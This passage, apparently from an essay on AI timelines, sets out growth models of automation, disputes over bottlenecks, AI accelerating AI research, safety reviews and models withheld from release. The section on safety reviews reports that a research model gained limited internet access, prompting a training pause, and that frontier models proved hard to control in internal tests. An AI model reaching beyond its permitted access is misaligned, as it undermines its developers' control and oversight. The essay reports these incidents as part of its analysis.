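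They fitted their model to American data and ran it forward. If automation continues as it has since 1950, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, growth keeps accelerating and income in the model becomes infinite around 2060. That happens only when machines take over the last tasks that people do. The LEAP panel's forecast of 5% growth in 2050, if AI progresses rapidly, lies between the two scenarios.

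The paper is a draft, and its weakest step is estimating which tasks machines had taken over in each period. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT for these estimates and openly call this their "heroic measurement". The larger dispute is about how fast automation will happen. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a talk by Jones, whose fastest scenario had growth of 13% a year by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, mainly because he thinks automation will come sooner. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) also traces most of the disagreement to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks.

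So the model can't predict when AI will transform the economy, but it does show that automating 90% of tasks could have very different effects from automating all of them. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) takes Jones's argument as a strong reason to expect modest growth for at least a decade or two. This follows only if important weak links last that long. AI that met the joint statement's definition of strong AGI would leave few weak links in desk jobs, and the rest would be in physical work, in the law and wherever customers insist on a person.

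### AI research inside a few companies

AI companies can avoid most of these delays when they use AI for their own research. They don't have to buy the model, their staff already know the technology, their software is modern, and a computer can check much of the work.

Some people therefore expect AI to transform AI research long before it changes most other work, as in the scenario *AI 2027*. According to *Monday AI Radar 12*, the policy writer Dean Ball wrote in February 2026 that America's leading laboratories had begun automating large fractions of their research and engineering. That month Amodei guessed that coding models were making Anthropic's progress 15–20% faster, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier. METR's figures for the autumn imply a speedup of about 70%.

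In December 2025, Patel thought it implausible that companies would reach AGI by training models one skill at a time, such as using web browsers or spreadsheets. He doubted that automated researchers that couldn't learn like a child would discover how children learn. He has since moved his forecast earlier because of METR's report.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer that better technical design can't remove obstacles outside the laboratory. An AI that had redesigned itself a hundred times would still have to wait for clinical trials. This is a good answer for medicine and most of the economy, but a much weaker one for AI research, where the main outside limits are chips, electricity and experiments. The answer also assumes that rapid progress in private wouldn't matter much until other people began to use the results.

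### Safety reviews and withheld models

Safety work adds a stage between research and release. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described new reviews that a model must pass before it moves from research to staff use, and again before public release. The company also now writes safety cases, which set out the evidence that a model is safe enough for its next use. It had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

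Axios reported on November 24, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI both had models far more powerful than their public ones and had found them hard to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believed the strongest models could be released safely, and some were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

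A fixed delay matters more when AI is improving quickly. Suppose the length of task AI can do doubles every four months, and a company waits six months before releasing each model. Its staff will have AI that can do tasks about 2.8 times as long as the public's AI can. If the delay grows to a year, the tasks will be eight times as long. Outsiders who judge AI by the models they can use will then greatly underestimate what the company's AI can do, and their forecasts will lag as well.

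An unreleased model can still affect people who never use it. It can speed up the design of its successor. Its developer can publish a proof it found, or let a few partners use it to find security flaws, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, which benefits everyone who runs the repaired software. An unreleased model can also do harm, as in the incident that led to OpenAI's pause. This is hard to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that risks arise mainly when people deploy AI.

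Harm from AI may generally spread faster than its benefits. Jones notes that weak links, which slow the gains from AI, could make the damage worse, because an attacker needs to break only one link in a chain. Someone who uses AI to hack a bank or a virology laboratory doesn't have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that attackers can skip slow organisational adoption, and add that rivals, especially governments, can match the leading models within months. Holding a model back would therefore give defenders some time, but probably not years.

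Caution doesn't always slow a technology down in the long run, either. Cruise put driverless cars on the road more aggressively than Waymo, then lost its licence to operate and fell behind. Narayanan and Kapoor believe Cruise's worse safety record was a large part of the reason.

### Observations that would tell the positions apart

New firms offer one of the better tests, because a company founded in 2026 has no old software, job descriptions or approval committees. If such companies do the same work as established competitors with a tenth of the staff, then AI is capable enough and the need to reorganise is holding the established firms back, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. If they still hire people for the same jobs, the models probably lack some ability the work requires, as Patel argued. The test works best in trades with few licences or regulations, where a new firm is free to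 organise itself differently.

| Observation | What it would support |
|---|---|
| New firms need far fewer people, while old firms hardly change for a decade | Slow reorganisation (Narayanan and Kapoor) |
| New firms need as many people as old ones, until a model that learns on the job appears and both change quickly | Missing ability (Patel) |
| AI revenue reaches trillions of dollars one to five years after human-level AI | Fast but not instant diffusion (Amodei) |
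| AI research keeps speeding up while other industries change little | Transformation inside a few companies first (AI Futures Project) |

More than one of these could happen. For example, old firms might be slow to reorganise around what AI can already do, and also be right to wait for abilities it doesn't have yet.

People already disagree about which figures to watch. An article in Second Thoughts stressed that AI was speeding up its own development by only 17% as much as *AI 2027* had predicted by then. A reader objected to the article's examples of businesses struggling with AI, which he thought mattered little compared with the rise in revenue. METR's later estimate has made the 17% figure look out of date, so critics who relied on it now have a weaker case against short timelines. They can still point to how few working hours people spend using AI.

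Tests of messy work would also help. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. If AI ran such businesses well and most owners still didn't use it, lack of ability would no longer be a good explanation. Narayanan and Kapoor plan to turn their testing project into an early warning system that shows when agents have become capable enough to transform work in particular fields. They say that agents reaching that level would test their claims about other barriers much more severely.

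The position about AI companies themselves is the hardest to check from outside, because the evidence is in the companies' own records. In the joint statement, both groups said that rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, and that companies should quickly disclose what their newest systems can do and what has gone wrong with them.
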